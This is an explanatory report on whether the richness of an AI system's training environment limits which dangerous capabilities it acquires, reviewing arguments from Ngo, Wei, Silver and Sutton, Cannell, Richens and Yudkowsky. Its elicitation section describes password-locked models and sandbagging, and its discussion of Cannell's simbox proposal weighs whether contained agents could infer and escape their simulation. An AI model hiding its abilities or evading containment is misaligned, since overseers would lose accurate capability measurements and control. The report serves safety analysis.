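# Does the Richness of the Training Environment Limit Which Dangerous Capabilities an AI System Acquires?

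## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Machine-learning systems acquire their abilities through training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better on some measure. Researchers disagree about how closely the resulting abilities match what was scored. Some think a system acquires only the abilities that its training environment can reward, so one trained in a limited environment, or without dangerous material, cannot become dangerous in the ways its developers left out. Others think training produces general skills that carry over to tasks nobody rewarded. The dispute is about *dangerous capabilities*, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as writing working software exploits (programs that use a flaw in other software to break into it) or helping someone make a biological weapon.

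Each view has an obvious example to support it. The best Go programs beat every human player at Go but can do nothing else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls such a system narrow AI, in contrast to general-purpose AI, which performs a variety of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is general-purpose, and it can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) states that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

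The contrast is not clean, because a Go program learns only from Go, whereas a language model learns from human writing in which computer security is one subject among thousands. Someone who thinks the environment sets the limit can reply that the language model's training data included the relevant material. Someone who thinks skills carry over can answer that reading about a task is very different from practising it. To make progress, they would have to agree on what counts as training, what counts as reward and what it takes to have an ability.

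### Training environments, loss and reward

The *training environment* is everything a learner gets feedback from. For a Go program, that means the board, the rules and an opponent, often a copy of the program. Go is a *closed world*, an environment with fixed rules and no outside information. For a language model, the environment includes the text it learns to predict and the tasks, simulators, software tools and other agents that developers train it with.

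Feedback comes in two main forms. The first is *prediction loss*, which measures how badly a model predicted something. A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. If it gave the actual next word probability *p*, the loss is −log₂ *p*. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and one eighth gives 3 bits. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, the loss is also the number of bits needed to transmit the true answer using the model's predictions as the code, so better prediction means better compression. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss.

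*Reward* is a score for an action or for a complete answer. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training that makes actions more likely when they earn more reward than the alternatives tried. For example, a model might write eight versions of a short program, two of which pass an automatic test. Training then raises the probability of the choices that led to those two. This requires only a way to score the attempts, so nobody has to supply a correct program.

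Modern language models receive the two forms of feedback one after the other, and Bengio and colleagues describe the usual order. Developers first collect and clean the training data, and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In *pretraining*, the model then learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a *base model*, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Post-training refines it. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning, and they apply RL, with rewards that come either from human preferences or from automatic checks in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the answer.

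This report therefore uses "reward" broadly, to include lower loss in pretraining. A model that correctly predicts the next line of a chemistry lesson gets lower loss, which shapes the model much as higher reward does later in training. Under a narrower definition, a base model would have no rewarded abilities, and the claim that learners acquire only rewarded abilities would be false merely because of how "reward" was defined.

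### What makes an environment rich

*Environment richness* is the number of different skills that help a learner get lower loss or higher reward in an environment. It depends on the feedback the learner gets, so a telephone in a simulated house adds nothing to richness if no score depends on making a call.

An environment's richness depends on the range of skills it rewards, not on its size or visual detail. A billion games of noughts and crosses reward the same few skills as the first thousand, while a short book of exercises in law, accounting and plumbing rewards many more. A text-only game in which players bargain, bluff and keep accounts rewards far more skills than a photorealistic simulator of an empty, straight road, which mostly rewards staying in lane.

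Noise is easier to mistake for richness, because noisy data are varied and hard to predict. Donoway and colleagues give a calculation that separates the two. Add up the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. Then subtract the loss that the finished model would incur on the same number of fresh examples. The remainder, which they call excess description length, is the amount of reusable structure that training has moved out of the data and into the model:

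EDL = (sum of losses on first sight of each example) − *n* × (average loss of the final model on new examples)

Suppose that someone labels 1,000 pictures by tossing a coin. During training, the model needs about 1 bit to encode each label when it first appears, or about 1,000 bits in all. Training doesn't make new coin tosses easier to predict, so the finished model would also need about 1,000 bits to encode the labels of 1,000 new pictures. The difference between the two totals is close to zero because the labels, though as unpredictable as possible, contain nothing to learn.

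Excess description length counts bits rather than skills, so it is not a measure of richness. A model that memorized a telephone directory would absorb many bits, but they would all serve one skill, recall. Counting skills requires judging where one skill ends and the next begins, a difficulty discussed below.

### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A *capability* is what a system can do when it is trying and well prompted, while a *propensity* is what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that may know how to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists capabilities and propensities separately. The capabilities include offensive cyber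 skill and the ability to evade human oversight, and the propensities include a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways.

A model acting on its own generally needs both the capability and the propensity to cause harm, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats the two together as drivers of risk. The claim about training environments, however, concerns only capabilities. A model that refuses every request for an exploit does not support the claim, because it might still be able to write one under other instructions, for other users or after a little retraining.

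*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (the quotation marks are the paper's). It also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. In practice, evaluators try on the system's behalf by rewording the prompt, supplying tools, allowing more attempts or briefly fine-tuning the model on the task. This work is called *elicitation*, which *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines as technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, so that evaluators can measure the full range it is likely to attain.

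Elicitation matters here because an ability that a model lacks can look the same from outside as one that nobody has managed to bring out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Anyone without the password would conclude that the abilities were missing. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered them. When the experimenters had no demonstrations but could judge the answers, RL often recovered them too, though somewhat less reliably. A model may also hide an ability without a password by performing below its capabilities on a test, which Bengio and colleagues call sandbagging.

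Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell a latent ability from a missing one, because it can elicit the first and teach the second. Donoway and colleagues point out that scores improve with more data in both cases and can start at the same level. The cases differ in how much information the training has to supply. A latent ability may surface after very little data and computation, within reach of people with few resources, whereas a missing one has to be learned from the training examples. When fine-tuning turns a model that never produces an exploit into one that reliably does, most of the ability was probably there already if the change took a dozen examples, but the examples probably taught it if the change took a hundred thousand.

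*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as out of a model's reach when the model's chance of solving it correctly is negligible, and as feasible when that chance stays clearly above zero. Even a long run of failures leaves some doubt about whether a task is out of reach. If a model's true success rate is *r*, the chance that it fails 128 times out of 128 is (1 − *r*)¹²⁸, which falls below 5% only once *r* passes roughly 3/128, or 2.3%. A model with a 2% success rate could therefore plausibly fail all 128 attempts. That rate hardly matters for an examination grade, but it would give about twenty working attacks to an attacker who can make a thousand attempts and check each one automatically.

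### Three versions of the claim

The claim that the training environment limits a system's abilities may mean any of three things, and the same observation can refute one of them without refuting the others. In a hypothetical case that helps distinguish them, a company pretrains a language model on ordinary programs, manuals and general prose, after removing everything about breaking into computers. It then applies RL: the model receives a faulty program with a set of tests and earns reward when its repair passes all of them. No task rewards an attack. Evaluators then give the finished model an unfamiliar program that contains a security flaw and ask for a working exploit.

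The *strong version* is that a learner acquires only abilities at tasks that earned it reward. If it is true, the debugging model will fail, however good the evaluators' elicitation is. Reliable success would count against it, because that would be *transfer*, which is better performance on tasks that were not in training, caused by training on others. But first the company must show that its removal process missed no accounts of attacks, since predicting them would have been a rewarded task, and the evaluators must show that their elicitation did not teach the model the ability.

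Whether the strong version can be usefully tested also depends on what counts as one task. If the task is "working with code", then writing an exploit was part of training and no result could refute the strong version. Defining the task as "repairing these particular programs" makes refutation too easy, because the model only has to repair a program it has not seen, which is the least anyone expects of it. The strong version is worth testing only if its defenders list the tasks beforehand and define them so that repairing new programs counts as practised and attacking them counts as new.

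The *moderate version* holds that a learner acquires only abilities whose component skills earned reward somewhere in training. Developing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, working out which input makes it fail, writing a program that produces that input, and turning the failure into control over the machine. Debugging rewards the early parts directly, because an engineer who wants to fix a crash usually begins by reproducing it, but it is much less clear that debugging ever rewards taking control. The model's success would be consistent with the moderate version if every part had earned reward somewhere, even if the whole never had. Success would count against this version if some necessary part had never earned reward. Researchers could check by testing each part separately and searching the training record for anything that rewarded it. Here too, they have to list the parts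 first, or a defender of the claim can always add another part afterward and trace it to something in the training data.

The *weak version* holds only that a learner's whole training history, including data, feedback and computation, bounds what it can do. The debugging model's success would be consistent with this version, since the model's skill with code came from its history in one way or another. Evidence against the weak version would have to be very strange. For instance, the model might write a working exploit for a processor whose secret instruction codes appear nowhere in its training and can't be inferred from it, without a manual or any chance to experiment. (If the prompt included a manual, the codes would come from the prompt, and only the skill of using them would come from training.) Hardly anyone would deny the weak version. It becomes informative once someone specifies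 quantities, such as how much data or computation a given ability requires.

The strong version implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. All three set upper limits, so they are not refuted if the debugging model fails to write an exploit. The failure is also poor evidence for any of them until someone has ruled out other explanations, such as too small a model, too little training or inadequate elicitation.

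### What depends on the answer

If the strong version is true, developers could prevent a dangerous ability fairly simply by leaving attacks out of the training tasks and text. The model would then not acquire the ability, whatever else it learned. If the moderate version is true, they would have to withhold at least one component skill that is necessary for every route to the ability. This would make the model less useful where ordinary work requires the same skill. For example, most customers want a programming assistant that can reproduce a crash. If the weak version is true, developers could do little except limit data, feedback or computation as a whole.

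The differences between these versions also matter for forecasting. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that covers the most advanced models, developers who sign commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to stating their assumptions and uncertainties. If the strong version is true, a signatory can tell from the list of training tasks which abilities its next model could acquire, and only their timing and level remain uncertain. If only the moderate version is true, the signatory has to track component skills, and the warning sign is that a model learns the last missing one, which may happen through a harmless task. If nothing beyond the weak version is true, forecasters have to rely on trends in data and computation and on tests of finished models. That would leave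 ample room for what Bengio and colleagues call emergent capabilities, which appear unexpectedly during training and which a forecaster would struggle to foresee even knowing every detail of the model's training.

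## The case that the environment sets a limit

The view that a learner's environment limits its abilities owes much to work on games, where researchers kept building programs that excelled at one thing and could do nothing else. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, turned this experience into a general argument in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020). He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as versatile as a human, and not about dangerous capabilities in particular. The argument also applies to dangerous capabilities, because a system with narrow abilities can do harm only in the field where it has them.

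### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo starts from the premise that designers will build powerful learning systems with few built-in assumptions, so what the systems learn will depend mostly on their training environment. This follows if the computer scientist Richard Sutton was right to argue, in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods that exploit more computation end up beating methods that build in researchers' own knowledge.

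Ngo then pictures training as movement across a landscape. Each point is a possible setting of the model's internal numbers, and its height is the loss that a model with those settings incurs in its environment. Training moves downhill in small steps. Because only the local slope determines each step, training can get stuck in a hollow even if there is much lower ground further away.

Ngo asks how much better generally intelligent models score than narrow ones in such a landscape, and whether the local slopes lead towards the general ones. The *easy paths hypothesis* is that in many environments general models score much higher and the slopes lead training towards them. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, even among complex ones made up of many separate tasks. Most models would then get stuck with specialised skills unless the environment had particular features.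 Ngo's candidates for these features include competition among many agents, realistic simulation and certain types of human feedback.

General intelligence could be the best solution in most environments and training might still not reach it, as a commenter noted in a summary that Ngo endorsed. In Go, for example, a program that could reason about anything might study its opponent's habits or invent a better way of searching for moves. But a small step towards general reasoning wins no games, so training would keep improving how well the program judges positions, where even a slight gain wins some games immediately.

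Ngo's main evidence is historical. Chess, Go and the real-time strategy game StarCraft needed less general intelligence than people had thought, and the programs that mastered them have abilities useful only in those games. Ngo concludes that a neural network becomes good at what its feedback measures and need not learn anything broader. A large network can even memorize random feedback. He argues that this pattern is likely to continue because developers measure loss on particular tasks, so they have no principled way to reward a model for solving a task in a way that carries over to others. They can add tasks, but they will never cover the full range that a general system would face. They can also use regularization, a set of techniques that discourage a model from just memorizing its examples. Ngo expected this to help, but thought researchers had little understanding of how far it could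 turn a hard-path environment into an easy one.

The games refute the idea that any sufficiently difficult task will produce general intelligence. They are weaker evidence about rich environments, because even a very difficult game may reward only a small set of skills. Ngo responds that rich environments may be hard to create. He expects simulators that allow flexible use of tools to be very difficult to build, and suggests that a model might need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to reason scientifically rather than repeat existing science. He also argues that human evolution does not show that easy paths to general intelligence are common, because only a species that had found one could ask how common they are.

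In the discussion under the post, Ngo extended the argument to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released that year. It was good at language but arguably could not reason, and he thought it plausible that progress from training on language alone would level off before a successor could reason. He called this the same type of evidence as the board games, though significantly weaker. Later language models can reason, but their developers had also changed the environment by adding RL on mathematics and programming to the prediction of text, so it remains unclear whether text alone would have been enough.

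### Were environments really in short supply?

One commenter objected that the field was held back by a lack of computing power and better algorithms, not by its environments. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a simulator that implemented the rules. Programs that struggled to master all 57 games in a standard Atari collection would not have done better with several hundred more. OpenAI had not gone through all of GPT-3's training text even once. If environments were the bottleneck, the commenter argued, researchers would be complaining that they had already solved all the available ones.

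Ngo largely conceded the point about 2020. He wrote that the claim that environments were *currently* a bottleneck was much weaker, and that his post was mainly about the coming decades. He did not accept that slow progress on existing tasks showed that other tasks would be no better. He proposed a thought experiment in which the field had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computation. If researchers still would not know what to train on to get much closer to AGI, he argued, environments would become the bottleneck unless somebody worked on them in the meantime.

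Both could be right, since computation may be scarce in one decade and suitable environments in the next. The commenter also pointed out that in RL computation is data, because an agent with more computing power can play more games. However, more games of the same kind do not make the environment richer.

### What happens when every attempt fails

In reinforcement learning, the landscape around a model can be completely flat, and a short calculation shows when. Most RL on language models uses some form of policy gradient. The model makes *N* attempts at a task, and training changes its internal numbers, written θ, by

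Δθ = η · (1/*N*) · Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *b*) · ∇ log π(*a*ᵢ)

Here π(*a*ᵢ) is the probability that the model produces attempt *a*ᵢ, and ∇ log π(*a*ᵢ) is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The attempt's reward is *r*ᵢ, the baseline *b* is often the group's average reward, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The update makes attempts with rewards above the baseline more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

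In the earlier example, a model writes eight programs and two pass their tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the baseline is 0.25. Each successful program gets a weight of +0.75 and each failed one a weight of −0.25, so training shifts probability from the failures to the successes. If all eight fail, the baseline and every weight are 0, so the update is zero and the model gets no better at the task. The update is also zero if all eight succeed.

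Rare successes therefore make for slow learning. If a model solves a task once in 100,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.00064

or 0.064%. Only about one group in 1,560 would teach the model anything, and the developer would pay for all the others. With a success rate of 1%, about 47% of the groups would contain a success. A developer who raises the rate from one in 100,000 to one in 100, by whatever means, gets useful updates more than 700 times as often.

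One way to raise the success rate is to change the environment. Suppose the task has five steps, the model has a one in ten chance of completing each step once it has completed the one before, and it earns reward only for completing all five. The overall success rate is again one in 100,000. If the environment also rewards the first step, 99.9% of the groups will contain at least one attempt that earns this reward, and almost all will also contain failures to compare it with. Once the model performs the first step reliably, it can learn the second in the same way, and then the rest. Intermediate rewards therefore make learning practical without any change to the task or the initial model. This is a good argument for something like the moderate version of the claim, on which component skills have to earn reward somewhere.

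The formula shows that a model learns nothing from a task on which it always fails, but this does not establish the strong version of the claim. The same parameters produce the model's behaviour on every task, so an update from training on program repair also changes the probability of writing a working exploit, perhaps from one in 100,000 to one in 100, which the formula does not rule out. Pretraining can also supply the first successes. Researchers have tried to measure how much RL adds to these by counting the problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, a measure called pass@k.

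Pretraining seldom stalls in this way, because every word in the text gives some feedback. Its limit is that it strengthens only skills that improve the model's predictions.

### Learning what can be checked

Five years after Ngo's post, the AI researcher Jason Wei applied the idea to individual tasks in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. His law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily somebody can verify a solution. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. Others are much harder to verify. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, for example, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

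Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in the relevant sense:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions as better or worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

The law applies directly to training environments because Wei equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to create an environment for RL. He explains the law by how much a model can learn. When checks are fast, reliable and graded, a developer can make many updates, and each one carries a lot of information. The calculation above shows the opposite extreme, in which nearly every update carries no information.

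Verifiability depends partly on preparation. Checking someone else's program by reading it is tedious, but a good set of tests, written once, can check any number of programs in seconds. Developers can thus bring a task within reach of training without changing the task. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly calls verifiability the most predictive feature to look at, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), and describes it as how far an AI can "practice" something. Practice requires an environment that lets the AI start afresh, allows many attempts, and has some way to reward them.

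Wei's law clearly applies to dangerous capabilities, although he does not discuss them. A developer can test an exploit by running it against a copy of the target program, which takes seconds and can happen on thousands of machines at once. Testing whether a biological agent works as intended requires slow laboratory work. The law therefore implies that RL will improve a model's hacking sooner than its practical skill at making biological weapons. The law does not cover what a model may learn about biology from text, because that learning does not require anyone to check an experiment.

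Wei's evidence is weaker than his wording suggests. He points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with the solved ones. The word "proportional" is also not literal, because Wei gives no unit for ease of training or for verifiability. And the law covers only tasks that somebody sets out to train a model on, so an ability that a model picks up while training on something else would not contradict it.

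### Human data as a ceiling

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that today's language models have an environment that is broad but still too poor. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson". They divide the recent history of AI by what systems learned from. In the era of simulation, RL agents matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II, but never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. Language models then gained breadth from human text, which contains examples of a huge variety of tasks. But in moving to human text, the field gave up an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself, which AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, had used to find new strategies in chess and Go.

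Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that human data impose two limits, one of them on knowledge. A system that imitates people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but existing human writing by definition does not contain new theorems and technologies. They also judged that developers had used up most of the high-quality sources that could improve a strong system, or soon would.

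The other limit comes from human judgement. When an expert rates a model's suggestion without seeing what happens if someone follows it, the model is rewarded for whatever the expert already thinks is good. It cannot discover a better strategy that the expert doesn't appreciate, a limit Silver and Sutton call an "impenetrable ceiling". They suggest that a model trained on human thought from a few centuries ago would have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and that one trained on thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People moved past these ideas by testing them against the world.

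Silver and Sutton would remove both limits by giving agents long streams of experience and *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. A health assistant's reward could be based on the user's resting heart rate, and a materials-design system's on measured tensile strength. Human reports also count if they come after the event, such as a rating from someone who ate a cake rather than an expert's guess from the recipe.

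Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. This shows that experience can take a system well beyond its human examples where a perfect checker exists. Health and education have no such checker, and heart rates or exam results are only rough measures of what people want, so the claim that experience would do the same in these fields was a prediction.

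Silver and Sutton agree with Ngo that the environment matters a great deal, but one of their arguments makes the limit much less reassuring. They refer to the hypothesis that a single reward, pursued effectively enough, could produce broadly capable intelligence, because achieving even a simple goal in a complex environment may require many skills. For example, an agent rewarded only for making a profit in a real economy could need to negotiate, write software, persuade people and possibly commit fraud. Even if an agent could acquire only the skills its environment rewards, it could acquire all of these, though its developer had listed none of them. Predicting which abilities an agent could acquire would require knowing everything that helps it earn its reward, which no one knows for a rich environment.

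### A safety plan based on the limit

Most of these writers treat the limit as an obstacle to progress, but Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, wants to use it for containment. He argues that an advanced system's abilities depend on its objective, its architecture (the design of its learning machinery) and its training environment. He thinks the pursuit of efficiency will lead developers to similar objectives and architectures, so they can control risk mainly through what they let the system learn about.

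Cannell proposes raising human-level agents in simulated worlds, which he calls simboxes, to find designs that are both intelligent and altruistic. The agents would grow up, cooperate and compete in a low-technology or fantasy setting, and would never learn that another world exists. Information would generally flow only outwards, to human judges who watch how the agents behave and can inspect their thoughts. Magic would replace technology as a difficult puzzle that gives power to whoever solves it. In one possible final test, an agent that has gained supreme power must choose between keeping it and giving up its life to resurrect all the others. Developers would then teach real-world knowledge only to the designs that pass. Early simboxes could be text adventures run by a language model, and later ones could be closer to the game Minecraft or full virtual reality.

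The plan is safe only if the agents cannot work out where they are. Cannell expects them to lack even the concepts of computation and simulation, and to have senses adapted to their own world's physics. He compares them to a genius born in a village around 400 BCE, who might at best become a Plato but would more probably become a farmer. Cannell writes that in practice a real agent's capability is "completely constrained by its training data". He qualifies this in his notes, saying that capability also depends on computation and architecture, and that an agent with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outside world from a single lifetime's observations. He thinks such an agent would need about as much computation as a whole civilisation, which its makers would almost certainly notice.

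This limit differs in kind from the one Ngo saw in games. Cannell's agents must be good general reasoners, or the tests would reveal little about the designs, but they lack knowledge. The plan therefore depends on general skill being unable to make up for missing facts, at least within the computation available. It would fail if an agent could work out enough of those facts from clues in its world.

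The first objection in the comment thread was about cost. Today's models learn quickly because human civilisation has already produced their training data. Developers of a sealed world cannot use that data freely, since the agents would learn about computers and machine learning from it. One commenter argued that the developers would have to recreate the process that generated the data by simulating many agents over a long time, and that the cost would be closer to that of simulating a civilisation than to that of training one agent.

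Cannell replied that an agent needs experience, not a copy of the internet. He expected about twenty years of experience to be enough, and said that many copies sharing what they learn could gather it roughly a hundred times faster. He argued that building a historical or fantasy world would be cheap compared with the agents. If developers did all their experiments in simboxes, the only extra expense would be one final training run outside, which he put at under $10 million. He cited VPT, a model that reached expert level in Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of human play. But this example partly supports the commenter, because the ten years came from recordings of human players, and a sealed world would have to produce its own equivalent.

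The same commenter asked how a simbox could test an agent that improves its own intelligence. If an agent brews a potion that makes it twice as clever, the simulators have to supply the extra cleverness, and they cannot supply algorithms they have not invented. Cannell answered that the brain is already close to the limit of efficiency, so he expected little room for sudden gains. If there was room, developers could give agents newly discovered algorithms mid-simulation and use the potion to explain the change within the story. They could also let designs that had proved safe "graduate" and help with research outside the simulation. The first answer depends on a contested view of the brain. The others let developers test improvements they already know about, but not the ones that worried the commenter, which an agent finds before the developers do.

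In another objection in the thread, the commenter was fairly confident that toy worlds could be rich enough to produce human-level AGI, but saw a trade-off between making a world realistic enough to judge an agent's values and preventing the agent from breaking out. Cannell's rule for what may enter a simbox does not remove this trade-off. Because a simulation with no outside information would be impossible, he asks only that designers filter out modern knowledge and anything else that does not fit the simulated world. The designers would still have to recognise in advance which details could help an agent reason its way to what was filtered out. Developers who remove dangerous material from a language model's training text face the same difficulty, but they have far more text to search, and the model has already been trained on a great deal of information about the real world.

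## The case that learning goes past what was rewarded

Some people who doubt that the environment is much of a limit accept that there is one but think human language already sets it very high. Others think that a learner with general skills will learn to do more than whatever tasks it was rewarded for.

### Language may already be rich enough

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended language as a training environment in the discussion under Ngo's post. He suspected that human intelligence took so long to evolve because of chicken-and-egg problems. Being able to speak is no use if nobody can understand, and neither is understanding speech if nobody can speak. The abilities that sustain a technological society also bring little advantage before such a society exists. A language model avoids these problems because people have already written down the results. GPT-3 was trained only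 to predict text, and it picked up a wide array of human-like concepts.

Byrnes thought GPT-3 fell short of general intelligence because of its architecture, and he expected a better architecture to reach it when trained on the same text. Ngo thought the problem was the task of predicting text and doubted that a different architecture would help. GPT-3 was a transformer, and transformers have since learned to reason with the help of RL, which counts against Byrnes's explanation.

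Rohin Shah, who summarised Ngo's post for a newsletter on AI alignment, had expected AGI later than many of his colleagues, partly because he found the hard paths hypothesis plausible. GPT-3's generality made him think that designing the environment might not be so difficult, so he moved his forecast earlier. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

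This view is compatible with the moderate version of the claim, that component skills must be rewarded somewhere in training, but it makes the list of rewarded components very long. Training on human text rewards a model for predicting how people do chemistry, write programs, commit fraud and plan wars. The training environment would then rule out few dangerous abilities unless somebody removed the relevant text.

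### One procedure for many tasks

A learner that has to add any two whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can memorise a million answers or learn one procedure for addition. The procedure takes far less memory and also works on numbers that weren't in the training tasks, such as 1,001. If there were only ten sums to learn, memorising them would take no more memory than learning the procedure. As tasks become more varied, a general procedure gains a larger advantage over a collection of special ones, and a learner that finds the general procedure can also do tasks that nobody rewarded.

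Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem in *General agents contain world models*. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works. Specifically, its choices must contain a *world model*, which gives the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

The proof assumes a simple environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions available, always sees which state it is in, and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes many steps in the right order, or find an engineer and report the fault. The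 *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The number δ is a measure of *regret*, meaning how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. From the agent's choices alone, Richens and colleagues can calculate an estimate *P̂* of each probability, and for any *n* above 1 the error is at most

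|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The calculation uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must choose between two goals for 100 presses: having the door open at most *k* times, or having it open more than *k* times. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely, so it picks "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 29 and "at most *k*" from 30 onwards. We can infer the 30% from the point where it switches. An agent that knew nothing about the door could not choose well for every *k*.

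The formula implies that an agent with a regret of 0.1 at depth 101 must encode the probability for this door to within about 0.07. With the same regret at depth 10,001, it must encode the probability to within about 0.007. Depth can even make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 10,001 must still encode the probability to within about 0.02.

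The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the door opened once in 1,000 presses, the permitted error for the agent with a regret of 0.1 at depth 101 would be about 0.005, nearly five times the probability of the door opening. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and know almost nothing about rare events. This matters for hacking because many attacks depend on something a program almost never does in ordinary use.

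The result does not hold for agents whose goals all lie one step ahead. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent whose choices stay optimal whatever value a transition probability takes, so its choices reveal nothing about that value. Roughly, an agent with one-step goals only has to know which action is best, and many different probabilities give the same ranking. If one button opens a door more often than another, it is the better choice whether the two work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time. Language models in pretraining also look only one word ahead, but this exception does not apply to them because they have to give a probability for every possible next word, not just choose the best one.

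Richens and colleagues trained agents on random movements through an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about regret. The researchers' method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The extended theorem also requires competence at fewer goals.

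Richens and colleagues offer the theorem as a possible explanation of emergent capabilities. Their proof requires an agent to be competent at only *n* simple either-or goals, yet such an agent has enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. This makes the strong version of the claim, that a learner acquires abilities only at rewarded tasks, look implausible, but it doesn't refute it. The agent's choices contain a world model, but the agent may not use one to plan, and it could encode a great deal about a computer while being unable to work out an attack. The theorem also starts with a competent agent, so it doesn't address Ngo's doubt that training would produce one.

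The world model also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. A program that could steer a game of Go into any position on request would have to know how Go works, but it would know no chemistry. Richens and colleagues say that an agent can generalise only as far as it can learn how the world works, and that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing a new goal in the same one.

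The theorem therefore implies that an agent's abilities are less closely tied to the tasks that earned it reward, but no less closely tied to its environment. In the earlier example, a company trains a model to repair programs and never to attack them. Repairs and attacks happen on the same computers and follow the same rules, so a model that becomes good at many kinds of repair may learn much of what an attacker needs to know.

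*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the idea to language models by training one to simulate the environments in which software agents work. It argues that predicting what happens next accurately requires reasoning, knowledge, and the ability to follow instructions and handle long contexts, which are also the foundations of a general agent. If prediction alone can require this much, learning to predict text may also require more than it seems to.

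### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training a model to predict human writing does not limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote it. His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model has to factor the product to predict what comes next, which is far harder.

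A model trained to predict the page is rewarded for factoring, even though the page's author never used that skill. The size of the reward can be measured in prediction loss. There are about 404 million ten-digit primes, so a model that can't factor the product of two of them has to guess the first factor, at a loss of up to about 29 bits. A model that can factor the product loses at most about 1 bit, for not knowing which factor comes first.

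Less contrived cases are common. Scientists writing a paper copy their results from an experiment, whereas a model has to predict them. A writer may polish a passage for days, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes an understanding of that person. Yudkowsky cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it.

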